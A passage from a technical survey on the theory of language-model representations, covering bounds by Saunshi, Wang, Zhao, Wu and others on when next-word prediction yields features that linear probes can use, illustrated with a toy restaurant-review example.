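If d is too small, a Quad model can miss the feature a task needs, as the restaurant reviews show. With q again 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, Ω* has two eigenvalues above zero. The larger, 0.44, has eigenvector (1, 1, 3), which represents how common "delicious", "bland" and "The" are overall. The smaller, 0.0128, has eigenvector (1, −1, 0), which represents the verdict. A Quad model with one feature therefore learns only word frequencies and gives "delicious" and "bland" the same embedding. With two features, it solves the sentiment task as well as p* does.

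Saunshi and colleagues bound how much the limits of Φ can raise the classification loss on any natural task. Let v be the word weights that solve the task on p*, and v⊥ the part of v that Φ cannot express. Dropping v⊥ changes the score by v⊥·p*, whose mean square is v⊥ᵀΩ*v⊥, with Ω* computed over the task's texts. If Φ spans the top d eigenvectors of Ω*, the loss rises by at most ‖v⊥‖√λ, where λ is the next eigenvalue. Since the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, λ is at most 1/(d + 1).

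With one feature, all of v lies outside Φ, so the feature doesn't help with the restaurant task, and the bound on the added loss is 8.84 × 0.113 = 1. With GPT-2's 768 features, the general limit on λ would lower the bound to 0.32 even if all of v still lay outside Φ. But a real Φ has to fit the whole corpus. If reviews make up 1% of the corpus, the eigenvalue for the verdict drops to 0.000128, and Φ captures the verdict only after every distinction that accounts for more of the variation in p*.

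In experiments, Quad's features did about as well as Φp from a similarly trained GPT-2, as expected if both are linear functions of p*. However, the eigenvector argument doesn't apply to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

### Wang's two-sided bound

Wang proves a version for cross-entropy using Bayes' rule, which converts next-word probabilities into the distribution of contexts in which a word occurs: p(s | w) = p*(w | s)p(s)/p(w), where p(w) is the word's overall frequency. In the restaurant example, 70% of the occurrences of "delicious" follow a favourable text and 30% follow an unfavourable one, while the proportions are reversed for "bland".

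The Hellinger distance H measures how far apart two such distributions are. Its square is 1 minus the sum, over all contexts, of √(p(s | w₁)p(s | w₂)), so H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For "delicious" and "bland", H² = 1 − 2√0.21 = 0.083 and H = 0.29.

The proof begins by splitting the excess loss ε, with the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, into an error in the word frequencies and an error in the context distributions:

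ε = Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/p̂(w)] + Σ p(w) KL(p(s | w)‖p̂(s | w))

The hats mark the model's versions of the same quantities. Neither sum can be negative, so the model's context distribution for word w diverges from the true one by at most ε/p(w).

With a softmax head, the model's distribution over contexts s for a word w is exp(φ_w·f(s) − A(φ_w)) times a factor that doesn't depend on w. A is the logarithm of the constant that makes the distribution sum to 1. The squared Hellinger distance between two words' context distributions is 1 − exp(−J), where J is the average of A at the two embeddings minus A at their midpoint. The curvature of A equals the variance of the features over the contexts. If this variance is between m and M in every direction that separates words, then J is between mD²/8 and MD²/8, where D is the distance between the two embeddings.

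Finally, the triangle inequality replaces the model's distributions with the true ones. With p_min for the frequency of the rarer word, the result is

√(1 − exp(−mD²/8)) − √(ε/p_min) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−MD²/8)) + √(ε/p_min)

When ε = 0, two words have the same embedding exactly when they have the same distribution of contexts. Embeddings must be close for words with similar contexts and separated for words with clearly different contexts.

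Word frequency also causes a complication here. Suppose "tasty" is always half as probable as "delicious". The two words then have the same context distribution, so the theorem requires equal embeddings. But with equal embeddings, a softmax head without extra parameters would predict equal probabilities for them. An exact model would need (φ_delicious − φ_tasty)·f(s) = ln 2 in every context, so the features could not vary in that direction. This makes m zero and the lower bound trivial, and the distance between the two embeddings would reflect only frequency. Adding a separate bias for each word solves the problem because the bias can absorb the difference in frequency. Wang's simulation includes these biases.

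### A test in an artificial language

The simulation uses the 48-word language whose excess loss Wang could calculate exactly. The words form 16 groups of three, and the groups form four larger communities. Words in the same group have identical context distributions but different frequencies, in proportions of about 50%, 29% and 21%. After any three words, the next word can come from only six of the groups. The transformers had 16 features and were given only word sequences, without group labels.

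Over the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' average embeddings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with H². A Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. The correlation rose during training as ε fell. Clustering the embeddings recovered the four communities more accurately when the correlation was higher.

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The bound is uninformative for a pair if the rarer word's frequency is at most ε, because √(ε/p_min) is then at least 1 and H always lies between 0 and 1. The best model had ε = 0.074, and at most 13 words can each have a frequency above that, so the bound is informative for at most 78 of the 1,128 pairs. Either cross-entropy training recovers the geometry for reasons that the worst-case analysis leaves out, or this language is an easy case because it is small and regular. A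 single simulation isn't enough to tell which.

Wang's guarantee for linear probes builds on the same Hellinger bound and requires the words for each class to have similar embeddings. The proof constructs a probe whose weight vector for each class is a weighted average of those embeddings. More labelled examples do not remove the error from averaging, but it is small if the embeddings are close together. The Hellinger bound shows that they are close if the words occur in similar contexts.

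For this step, the guarantee requires √(ε/p_min) to be below 1, where p_min is the frequency of the rarest word in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of V words, that frequency is at most 1/V, so ε must be below 1/V. This limit is 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 0.021 in the simulation, where every trained model exceeded this limit. Probes in the simulation nevertheless improved as Wang increased the number of labels from 50 to 1,000.

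### When only the set of possible words matters

Wang's constants stay finite only if the features do. Zhao and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which a model trains toward the lowest possible loss on the training text and its logits grow without limit. This happens because softmax can never give a word a probability of exactly zero, so the model keeps lowering the scores of words that never follow a given context.

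To study this limit without modelling a transformer, they let each distinct context have any feature vector at all. This is an "unconstrained features" model. They add a penalty on the squared lengths of the features and output embeddings, find the best solution, and shrink the penalty to zero. If there are at least as many features as words in the vocabulary, the table of logits separates into two parts:

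logits ≈ L_in + R·L_mm, with R growing to infinity

L_in stays finite and sets the ratios between the probabilities of words that do follow a context. L_mm separates these words from all others by a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which tends to make the table low-rank. L_mm depends only on which words follow each context, not how often. Because R grows, L_mm eventually determines the directions of all the vectors. The vectors for two contexts that can be followed by the same set of words end up pointing in the same direction, even if the probabilities differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

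L_mm takes a lot of computation to find, so the paper approximates it with a table. The table starts with a 1 wherever a word follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, and each column's mean is then subtracted. In this approximation, contexts are similar if many of the same words follow them, and words are similar if they follow many of the same contexts.

The theory was tested on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. A four-layer transformer with 128 features, trained to within about 10⁻⁴ of the lowest possible loss, closely matched the predicted pattern of similarities. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar embeddings. A 12-layer model trained on 100 unedited stories also matched the theory's approximation.

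The theory doesn't transfer easily to large models, which have far fewer features than vocabulary words and stop training well above the lowest possible loss. Reaching that loss would probably be harmful, because most long contexts occur only once. Each of these has a single following word, so subspace collapse would give the same direction to all those that precede "the". Zhao and colleagues also use the vanishing penalty only as a stand-in for gradient descent, and don't prove that the two agree here.

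Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, examine the singular vectors of the same table of ones and zeros. They used sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is...", completed with plants or animals. The first singular vector separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. They show that with a squared loss in place of cross-entropy, training learns directions with larger singular values faster, so the model learns broad categories before fine ones.

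### Antonyms

Opposites are an obvious difficulty for the distributional hypothesis, because "delicious" and "bland" fit the same gaps in the same sentences. Suppose that restaurant reviews are 1% of all contexts, that opinion words occur only there, that "The" is equally probable everywhere, and that "tasty" always has the same odds against "delicious". The Hellinger distances from "delicious" are then:

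| Word | Distance H from "delicious" |
|---|---|
| tasty | 0 |
| bland | 0.29 |
| The | 0.95 |
| diesel (never in reviews) | 1 |

The antonym is much closer than an unrelated word but not as close as the synonym. The distance between "delicious" and "bland" comes from the preceding text's evidence about the verdict. If the text never revealed the verdict, q would always be 0.5, the distance would be zero, and the two words could share an embedding without making predictions any worse.

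Wang's bound is fairly sharp in this case, within a factor of two of the true threshold. "Delicious" has a frequency of 0.002 in the whole corpus, so the bound rules out a shared embedding once ε falls below 0.083 × 0.002, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ nats. A model that gave the two words the same embedding would have to predict them equally often in every context, which would add at least 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats to its loss.

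In the long-training limit of Zhao and colleagues, the two words become harder to separate by direction. Favourable and unfavourable reviews can be followed by the same words, so their features end up pointing the same way. A linear probe can still tell the reviews apart, because the theory also implies that (φ_delicious − φ_bland)·f(s) equals the log-ratio of the two words' probabilities, which is 0.85 when q = 0.9 and −0.85 when q = 0.1. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, can therefore be close to 1 for contexts that a probe separates without error.

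The embeddings from the children's stories are consistent with this explanation. The adjectives "clever", "fat", "furry", "lively" and "little" all had very similar embeddings, as did the verbs "go", "eat", "sing", "wear" and "play". The words in each group have the same grammatical role but hardly any meaning in common.

This weakens Saunshi and colleagues' informal argument that Φ will suit most tasks, because that argument relies on the top eigenvectors of Ω* capturing large differences in meaning. "Good" and "bad" differ greatly in meaning but only slightly in their contexts. Whether the top d directions capture their difference depends on d and on how much of the corpus expresses opinions. GPT-2's 768 dimensions were evidently enough for film reviews, since Φp classified them well.

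### Rare words

If "scrumptious" and "insipid" behaved like "delicious" and "bland" but were a thousand times rarer, the bound would rule out a shared embedding only for ε below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Some of this weakness is unavoidable because the loss weights each word's context distribution by the word's frequency. If a model's predictions for the contexts of a one-in-a-million word are off by one nat, the overall loss rises by only a millionth of a nat. Wang concludes that a better architecture can't generally make up for a corpus in which the relevant words rarely occur.

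A perfect model would still place rare words correctly. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to φ_w is the average of (p(w | s) − p*(w | s))f(s), and at the optimum it is zero for every word, however rare. Away from the optimum, each occurrence of a word pulls its embedding towards the features of that context, while every context in which the model gives the word some probability pushes the embedding away from that context's features. For words that almost never occur, nearly all the updates are pushes, and these are similar from one such word to another. Rare words can therefore end up near one another just because they are rare.

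Byte-pair encoding reduces the problem by splitting most rare words into several more common tokens. But such a word no longer has its own output embedding, so none of these theorems determines where a model puts it.

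## What accurate predictions leave undetermined in the features

The guarantees so far apply to the features f only under extra assumptions, such as log Z being quadratic (Saunshi and colleagues) or output embeddings being similar within each class (Wang). Accurate predictions alone don't guarantee useful features, because a model can predict almost perfectly while a simple classifier on its features fails.

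In *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) construct two examples. They assume that p* comes from a softmax, so every word has a true logit in every context, and that the label is a simple function of a few words' true logits. They then ask whether the same kind of function also gives the label when applied to the logits of a trained model whose predictions are close to p*.

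### Rare words and shifted logits

The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights the error on each word by the word's true probability, so large errors on rare words are cheap. If a word has probability r and the model sets its logit too low by s, the divergence in that context is

sr + ln(1 − r(1 − e⁻ˢ))

The second term is negative, so the loss increases by less than sr. Wu and colleagues prove the looser bound 2sr. If a word has probability 10⁻⁵ and the model's logit for it is 10 too low, their bound is 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the actual increase is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ nats. The model then gives the word a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The score of any classifier that gives this logit a weight of c changes by 10c, which can easily reverse the label.

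The theorem applies to a classifier that keeps its old weights. If the logit were too low by 10 in every context, a new probe could correct this with its constant term. But errors that vary between contexts can add just as little to the loss, and no constant can correct them. A new probe would then have to rely on other words. It could do this for restaurant reviews, because "delicious" and "bland" provide the same evidence as rarer words such as "scrumptious", but not for a task whose only evidence is in rare words.

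A classifier on the probabilities p does not have this problem. With weights of at most 6.25, as in the restaurant task, a word with probability 10⁻⁵ contributes at most 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to the score, however wrong its logit is. The problem comes from the logarithm, which also helped f outperform Φp when opinion words were unlikely.

Wu and colleagues argue that real tasks shouldn't depend on whether a word has probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰. They therefore restrict attention to classifiers that ignore every logit below a threshold:

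score = Σ aⱼ max(zⱼ − bⱼ, 0)

Here zⱼ is the logit of task word j, bⱼ is its threshold and aⱼ is its weight.

These classifiers also fail in the other example. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so no probability changes. A model can therefore match p* exactly while all its logits lie below the thresholds, and the classifier's score is then zero for every text. New thresholds would correct a shift that is the same in every context, but the shift can also differ between contexts, including those that appear only after the classifier has been trained. The shift cancels in a linear probe that subtracts the logit of "bland" from that of "delicious", as it does in any weighted sum of logits whose weights add up to zero.

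### The anchor vector

Shifts would not matter if Z were the same in every context, since each logit would then equal the word's log-probability plus a fixed constant. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* derives a nearly constant Z from evenly spread word vectors. But Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models, the output embeddings tend to point in similar directions and log Z varies widely between contexts.

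They propose a weaker regularity. Set aside the few most probable words in a context, call the rest the bulk, and let Z_bulk be the sum of exp(logit) over the bulk words. The anchor-vector hypothesis is that some fixed vector v₀ satisfies

f(s)·v₀ ≈ log Z_bulk(s)

in every context. Subtracting f·v₀ from a word's logit then gives, approximately, the logarithm of the word's probability divided by the total probability of the bulk. A shift changes both parts of the subtraction equally and cancels, and the result, f·(φ_w − v₀), is still linear in the features. In the restaurant example, if "The" is the only bulk word, its output embedding is an exact anchor vector.

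Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each model, they removed the k most probable words in every context and fitted v₀ by least squares. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 625.8 | 665.2 | 727.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.73 | 0.074 | 0.0022 |
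| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.77 | 0.065 | 0.0019 |
| OPT-125M | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.0006 |
| OPT-350M | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.0006 |

For most of the models, the errors are small compared with log Z_bulk, which is around 10, with a standard deviation of similar size. Part of the good fit may come from a large component c shared by all the output embeddings. The term c·f would then appear in every logit and therefore in log Z_bulk, and a linear fit would capture it automatically. This would account for much of the variation, but not for the improvement when the most probable words are removed.

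The hypothesis fails badly for the smallest GPT-2, where the typical error is at least 25 nats. Wu and colleagues mention GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M as weaker cases but do not discuss this one. Yet Saunshi and colleagues, who counted the model's parameters as 117 million, found that its features classified film reviews well. Useful features therefore do not require an anchor vector, even if one helps to prove that they are useful. Nobody seems to have published the same test for newer models.

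### What the anchor vector guarantees

Given an anchor vector, Wu and colleagues bound how often a thresholded classifier on the trained model's features gives the wrong label:

error rate ≤ 288ε / (μ p_b² Γ²)

As before, ε is the excess loss. The overlap coefficient is written μ here instead of γ, and p_b is the lowest total probability of the bulk words in any context. Γ is the normalised margin, which measures how clearly the true logits separate the classes. It equals the smallest absolute value of the true classifier's score on any text, divided by the product of the number of task words and the largest |aⱼ|.

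The theorem requires that the bulk contain no task words and that both p* and the trained model have an anchor vector whose error never exceeds some ε_b. Γ must lie between 8ε_b and 6, and with m task words, every threshold bⱼ must be at least ε_b − ln(4m).

The proof shows that every mislabelled text uses up some of the excess loss. To reverse the label, the model's score has to move by at least the margin. This requires an error either in the total probability of the bulk or in the probabilities of the task words. By Pinsker's inequality, the error adds at least p_b²Γ²/288 nats to the divergence on that text, so a model with a small ε can make such errors only rarely. (The published proof seems to mix two definitions of total variation distance that differ by a factor of two. Correcting this would raise the general constant to 1,152, but 288 still holds in the example below.)

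Let the label of a restaurant review be its more probable verdict, with q equal to 0.9 or 0.1. Give "delicious" weight 1 and "bland" weight −1, and set both thresholds to ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The score is then 0.85 or −0.85, so Γ = 0.42, and p_b = 0.6 because "The" is the bulk. With μ = 0.01, the bound is about 446,000ε, so it guarantees an error rate below 5% only if ε is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The true requirement is milder, because a model mislabels a favourable review only if it makes "bland" at least as probable as "delicious". That adds at least 0.033 nats to its loss on that review, about 150 times the minimum in the proof.

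The measurements on GPT-2 and OPT do not establish that the theorem applies to them, because the theorem requires a limit on the anchor vector's error in every context, and the test measured only an average. For GPT-2 XL with 100 words removed, the root-mean-square error is 0.25. Even if no context had a larger error, Γ would have to be above 2 for the theorem to apply. With two task words and equal weights, this means one word would have to be about 60 times as probable as the other in every text. Removing 10,000 words reduces the required Γ to 0.35, but it leaves very little probability in the bulk, and the bound grows as 1/p_b².

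### Models with identical predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how much the features of two models can differ if the models give every word the same probability in every context. Let the models have features f and f′ and output embeddings φ and φ′. The ratio of two words' probabilities does not depend on Z, so taking its logarithm gives

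(φ′_a − φ′_b)·f′(s) = (φ_a − φ_b)·f(s)

for any words a and b. Now choose d pairs of words whose differences are linearly independent in each model, and use these differences as the columns of two square matrices, L′ and L. The d equations together say that L′ᵀf′(s) = Lᵀf(s), so

f′(s) = Mf(s), where M = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

M is invertible and the same for every context. Any invertible M is possible, because multiplying the features by M and the output embeddings by (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the logits unchanged. The two matrices cancel in the inner product, as they do, for example, when f is doubled and Φ is halved.

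The proof needs a diversity condition. In the form used in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024), the features over all contexts must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between output embeddings. The second requirement takes at least d + 1 words. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 features. If the condition holds and two models with d features give the same probabilities, their features f differ at most by an invertible linear map. Adding one fixed vector to every output embedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it does not affect f.

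A linear probe can undo the change. If weights v work on f, then (M⁻¹)ᵀv gives the same scores on f′. For example, if a model stores the difference and the sum of the two restaurant features rather than the features themselves, the probe's weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 0) and its accuracy stays the same. The quadratic assumption of Saunshi and colleagues also still holds, since a linear change of variables turns one quadratic function into another.

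In practice, M may still make a probe less accurate. M could shrink the direction that contains the verdict by a factor of a thousand, and the probe would then need weights a thousand times larger. Most probes penalise large weights when labels are scarce, so they might miss the verdict. M can also change the distances and cosine similarities between features, so identical predictions don't determine which contexts have similar features.

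Without the diversity condition, the predictions constrain the features far less. If the restaurant model has a third feature, g(s), and the third entry of every output embedding is 1, the model adds g(s) to all three logits, and softmax cancels it. So g(s) could be the length of the review, the verdict itself or random noise without changing the predictions. The shifts of Wu and colleagues can enter the features this way. If the condition holds and the number of features is fixed, a shift can only be a linear function of f, and a new linear probe can correct for it.

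Marconato and colleagues prove a general version that also covers models with different numbers of features. Two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their features that affect the probabilities. Parts that don't affect the probabilities can differ in any way.

*All or None* is named for the result that properties such as linear separability can hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. Suppose that adding the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text makes the model predict "yes" or "no", and that a linear probe on the features of the text without the question gives the same two probabilities. If the probe uses only the part of the features that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has such a probe. If it uses the free part, as a probe on g(s) would, another model with identical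 predictions may lack the information the probe needs. The theorem explains why equivalent models share the property, but not why any of them has it.

The components that predictions leave free seem to be small in trained models. Researchers often plot features or output embeddings along their directions of greatest variance and find regular patterns, such as nearly parallel steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues point out that large free components would dominate such plots and hide the patterns. They suggest that developers may happen to set the number of features so that the diversity condition holds, or that the architecture and training algorithm may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

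The part of the features that predictions leave undetermined matters more when a system feeds its features back in as input instead of choosing a word at each step. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) adds a randomly drifting feature that the output layer ignores. Next-token predictions remain perfect, but the mean squared error in forecasting the features grows in proportion to the number of steps.

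All these results compare one trained model with another. They do not show that the features correspond to the variables that generated the text, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes.

### Models with nearly identical predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions do not imply nearly linear relations between features. The theorem would need that implication to be useful in practice, because separately trained models never agree exactly.

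For example, suppose a model has two features and a vocabulary of four words. Its contexts fall into four groups, which are almost always followed by "great", "superb", "dull" and "awful" respectively. The output embeddings of these words have length 10 and point north, east, south and west, in that order. Each context's feature vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the embedding of its usual next word. A diagonal line separates the contexts of the two positive words from those of the two negative words, so a linear probe for sentiment makes no mistakes.

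Suppose "superb" and "dull" swap places, and the features of their contexts move with them. Each context's features still point towards its own word, which keeps a probability above 0.9999. Only the probabilities of the unlikely words change, and the divergence between the two models is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats. But the positive words now lie to the north and south and the negative words to the east and west, so no straight line can put more than three of the four groups on the correct side. Increasing the length of the output embeddings from 10 to 20 reduces the divergence to 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats without changing the features.

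A classifier on the four probabilities, with weights of 1 for the positive words and −1 for the negative ones, works equally well for both models, so the first theorem of Saunshi and colleagues still holds. Their second theorem does not cover the rearranged model because the task is no longer natural with respect to that model's Φ.

Nielsen and colleagues used the same kind of rearrangement in their general proof and measured its effect in a simulation. As they increased the length of the output embeddings from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a linear map connects them and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

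In real text, such rearrangements raise the loss more when several next words are plausible, because the loss is sensitive to errors in their probabilities. But most words are implausible in any given context, and the loss has little influence on their exact probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two features. In one model the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in a retrained model it lay between cars and horses. The models performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1 nats.

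### Matching logits instead of probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed that a different measure of closeness between two models' predictions does limit how much their features can differ. They subtract the average logit in each context, so that adding the same number to every logit has no effect, and take the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of logits. Unlike the divergence, this distance counts logit errors on rare and common words equally. If a word has probability 10⁻⁵ and its logit is lowered by 10, the divergence is only 9 × 10⁻⁵, but the logit distance is about 10.

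A small logit distance protects linear probes. Suppose a linear layer followed by softmax gives the exact probabilities of some concept from one model's features. The best such probe on the other model's features then has a divergence from those probabilities of at most

½‖A‖² × (logit distance)²

The matrix A expresses the probe's weights as combinations of the output embeddings, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The guarantee is therefore strongest for concepts that a probe can read from the logits with small weights.

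Pre-training, however, minimises the divergence, and a small divergence only weakly limits the logit distance. If no word's probability falls below τ in either model, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 128,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/128,000, so this factor is at least 7 × 10⁷. Even at a divergence of 10⁻⁶ nats, the bound would allow a squared distance of 71. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is nearly the best possible for a closely related divergence, so a better proof is unlikely to tighten the bound much.

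They also trained "student" image classifiers to imitate a "teacher", using either the divergence or the logit distance as the loss. On an artificial dataset, both kinds of student matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher's features was 0.58 for students trained on divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logits. On pictures of birds, linear probes could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's features. For students trained on divergence, the probes did only slightly better than guessing among the 33 attributes, although these students classified the birds more accurately than those trained on logits.

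On both datasets, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower divergence from the teacher. They were therefore better imitators by either measure, which partly confounds the comparison. None of the models was a language model, and the bird classifiers had only ten features.

Results from trained language models are more encouraging. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that features just before the output layer were more linearly related across sizes than those of earlier layers. The theorems cannot explain this, because the models' predictions are not close. On the Wikipedia text that Wu and colleagues used, the losses of the smallest and largest GPT-2 differ by 0.52 nats. Wider networks also learned more similar features in Roeder and colleagues' experiments on images and in Nielsen and colleagues' experiments with classifiers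 trained on artificial two-dimensional points. Something in training or architecture seems to favour similar features even where the loss would permit different ones, although trained models with equal loss can differ in how well they transfer.

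## Recovering a hidden cause from predicted words

To show that features contain the verdict of a review or the topic of an article, theorists have to make assumptions about how verdicts and topics influence the text. Most latent-variable accounts then use the same short calculation to recover the hidden variable from predictions.

### The recovery identity

Let Z be the hidden variable, V the text that the model sees and U what it predicts, such as the next word. By the law of total probability,

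P(u | v) = Σ_z P(u | z, v) P(z | v)

Now assume that U and V are independent given Z, so that someone who knew Z would learn nothing more about U from reading V. Then P(u | z, v) = P(u | z), and the sum is a product of matrices:

P[U|V] = P[U|Z] P[Z|V]

Each column of P[U|Z] lists the probabilities of U for one value of Z, and each column of P[Z|V] is the posterior distribution of Z given one text. When U is the next word, P[U|Z] is the emission matrix and the columns of P[U|V] are the vectors p*.

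If the columns of the emission matrix P[U|Z] are linearly independent (non-degeneracy), the matrix has a left inverse L, with L P[U|Z] = I. Multiplying both sides of P[U|V] = P[U|Z] P[Z|V] on the left by L gives L P[U|V] = P[Z|V]. The same linear function L therefore turns predictions into posteriors for every text.

In the restaurant reviews, p*(delicious) = 0.1 + 0.2q, so

q = (p*(delicious) − 0.1)/0.2

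A prediction of 0.26 for "delicious" correctly gives q = 0.8. The formula q = (0.3 − p*(bland))/0.2 also works, as does the average of the two, q = ½ + (p*(delicious) − p*(bland))/0.4, because a matrix with three rows and two columns has many left inverses. The three formulas differ only in how much they amplify errors in the predicted probabilities. If a model's two probabilities have independent errors of about 0.01, the error in q is about 0.05 with either single-word formula and 0.035 with the average.

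A linear probe on the predicted probabilities can learn L from labelled reviews, so L need not be known in advance. The identity thus proves that, for this model of text, the verdict is a natural task in the sense of Saunshi and colleagues. The first formula remains approximately correct when the predictions have a small excess loss ε. By Pinsker's inequality, its root-mean-square error is at most √(ε/2)/0.2, which is 0.1 when ε is 8 × 10⁻⁴ nats on the reviews.

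### Verdicts that predict the same words

Suppose some reviews have a third verdict, "mixed", with word probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). This column is the average of the other two, so the columns are no longer linearly independent. A review that is certainly mixed and a review that is equally likely to be good or bad now give the same prediction, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). No function of that prediction, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart. (The probabilities of the next two words taken together do differ.)

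The word probabilities still determine part of the posterior. The difference p*(delicious) − p*(bland) equals 0.2 × (P(good) − P(bad)), however probable "mixed" is, so we can use a probe to tell which way a review leans, but not whether the reviewer was ambivalent or there was little evidence.

With slightly different numbers, the left inverse exists but is nearly useless. If mixed reviews had probabilities (0.19, 0.19, 0.62), the columns would be linearly independent and P(mixed) would equal (p*(The) − 0.6)/0.02. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probability of "The" would then change the estimate of P(mixed) by 0.5.

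### How many labels the identity saves

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) turned the identity into a guarantee about labelled examples. Its model predicts a vector U from V with the smallest possible squared error, so its prediction is the average of U given V = v, written ψ(v). If U has a 1 for the word that occurs and a 0 for every other word, ψ(v) is p*.

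They first assume that the label is the hidden variable, so U and V are independent given the label. If the label has k possible values and the k averages of U, one for each value, are linearly independent, the best prediction of the label from V is exactly a linear function of ψ(v).

One of their examples shows how learning to predict U can make Y much easier to predict. The label Y is 1 or −1, V is Gaussian with mean Yμ₁, and U is Gaussian with mean Yμ₂. If the labels are equally common, the best prediction of Y from v is tanh(μ₁·v), which is not linear in v. The learned prediction of U, ψ(v), is tanh(μ₁·v) times the vector μ₂. Because ψ(v) already includes the nonlinear function, its inner product with μ₂ gives the best prediction of Y up to a constant factor.

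With n labelled examples and label noise of variance σ², the probe's excess squared error is at most about kσ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of labels needed grows with the number of classes, not with the complexity of ψ. A linear classifier on counts of 13,848 different words would ordinarily need labels in proportion to 13,848, but under the theorem, the probe for sentiment, which has two classes, needs them in proportion to 2.

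Lee and colleagues tried this on the SST film reviews, training a linear model to predict a 300-number summary of one review from the word counts of another. The resulting features outperformed the word counts, especially when labels were scarce. However, they paired each review with a random review of the same class. This makes the two reviews independent given the label, but it requires labels to build the pre-training data, and the text of a single review doesn't contain such pairs. The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether natural text satisfies the independence assumption.

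### Topics instead of verdicts

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, applied the identity to documents. Their network does not predict words. It sees two half-documents and learns to tell whether they belong together. If real and mismatched pairs are equally common, the best odds for halves x and x′ are

P(x, x′)/(P(x)P(x′)) = P(x′ | x)/P(x′)

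The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI that word2vec estimates for pairs of words. As the right-hand side shows, the odds also equal the predicted probability of x′ given x, divided by the overall probability of x′. The recovery identity applies if each document has a single topic and its words are independent given that topic. We fix some "landmark" half-documents and list the odds of x with each. If the landmarks differ enough, a left inverse converts this list into the posterior over topics.

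Most documents mix several topics in different proportions. The hidden variable is then the set of proportions, which can take infinitely many values, so a finite list of odds cannot determine its whole posterior. Tosh and colleagues prove that the odds still determine the posterior average of any polynomial in the proportions, under two conditions. Each topic must have an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic, and documents that mix all the topics must have positive probability. With 20 topics, the number of landmarks needed is 21 for polynomials of degree one, 231 for degree two and 1,771 for degree three.

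Their bound for imperfect networks is much weaker. It contains the factor 1/(1 − f_max)⁴, where f_max is the highest probability the network may give to a pair being real. If the rarest landmark has probability one in a million, the general value they derive for f_max makes this factor about 10²⁴. They suspect the true dependence is milder.

Simulations support these results. Networks were trained on the matching task using documents of about 30 words generated from 20 artificial topics, and the left inverse was then applied. The most probable topic was usually the correct one when the topics had distinct vocabularies. Accuracy fell as the topics became more similar, though more data or a wider network partly offset the drop. Because the simulations used the true left inverse, they don't measure how many labels a probe would need to learn one. On AG News, where probes did have to learn from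 labels, the contrastive features clearly beat word counts when labels were few, but they beat averaged word2vec vectors only slightly.

Training the network does not require knowing which topic model produced the documents. *Understanding The Robustness of Self-supervised Learning Through Topic Modeling* (Luo, Wu et al., 2022) proved that both reconstruction-based and contrastive objectives recover useful posterior information for general topic models. In the paper's experiments, networks trained this way matched Bayesian inference with the correct topic model and outperformed inference with a wrong one.

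### Maximum likelihood for other hidden variables

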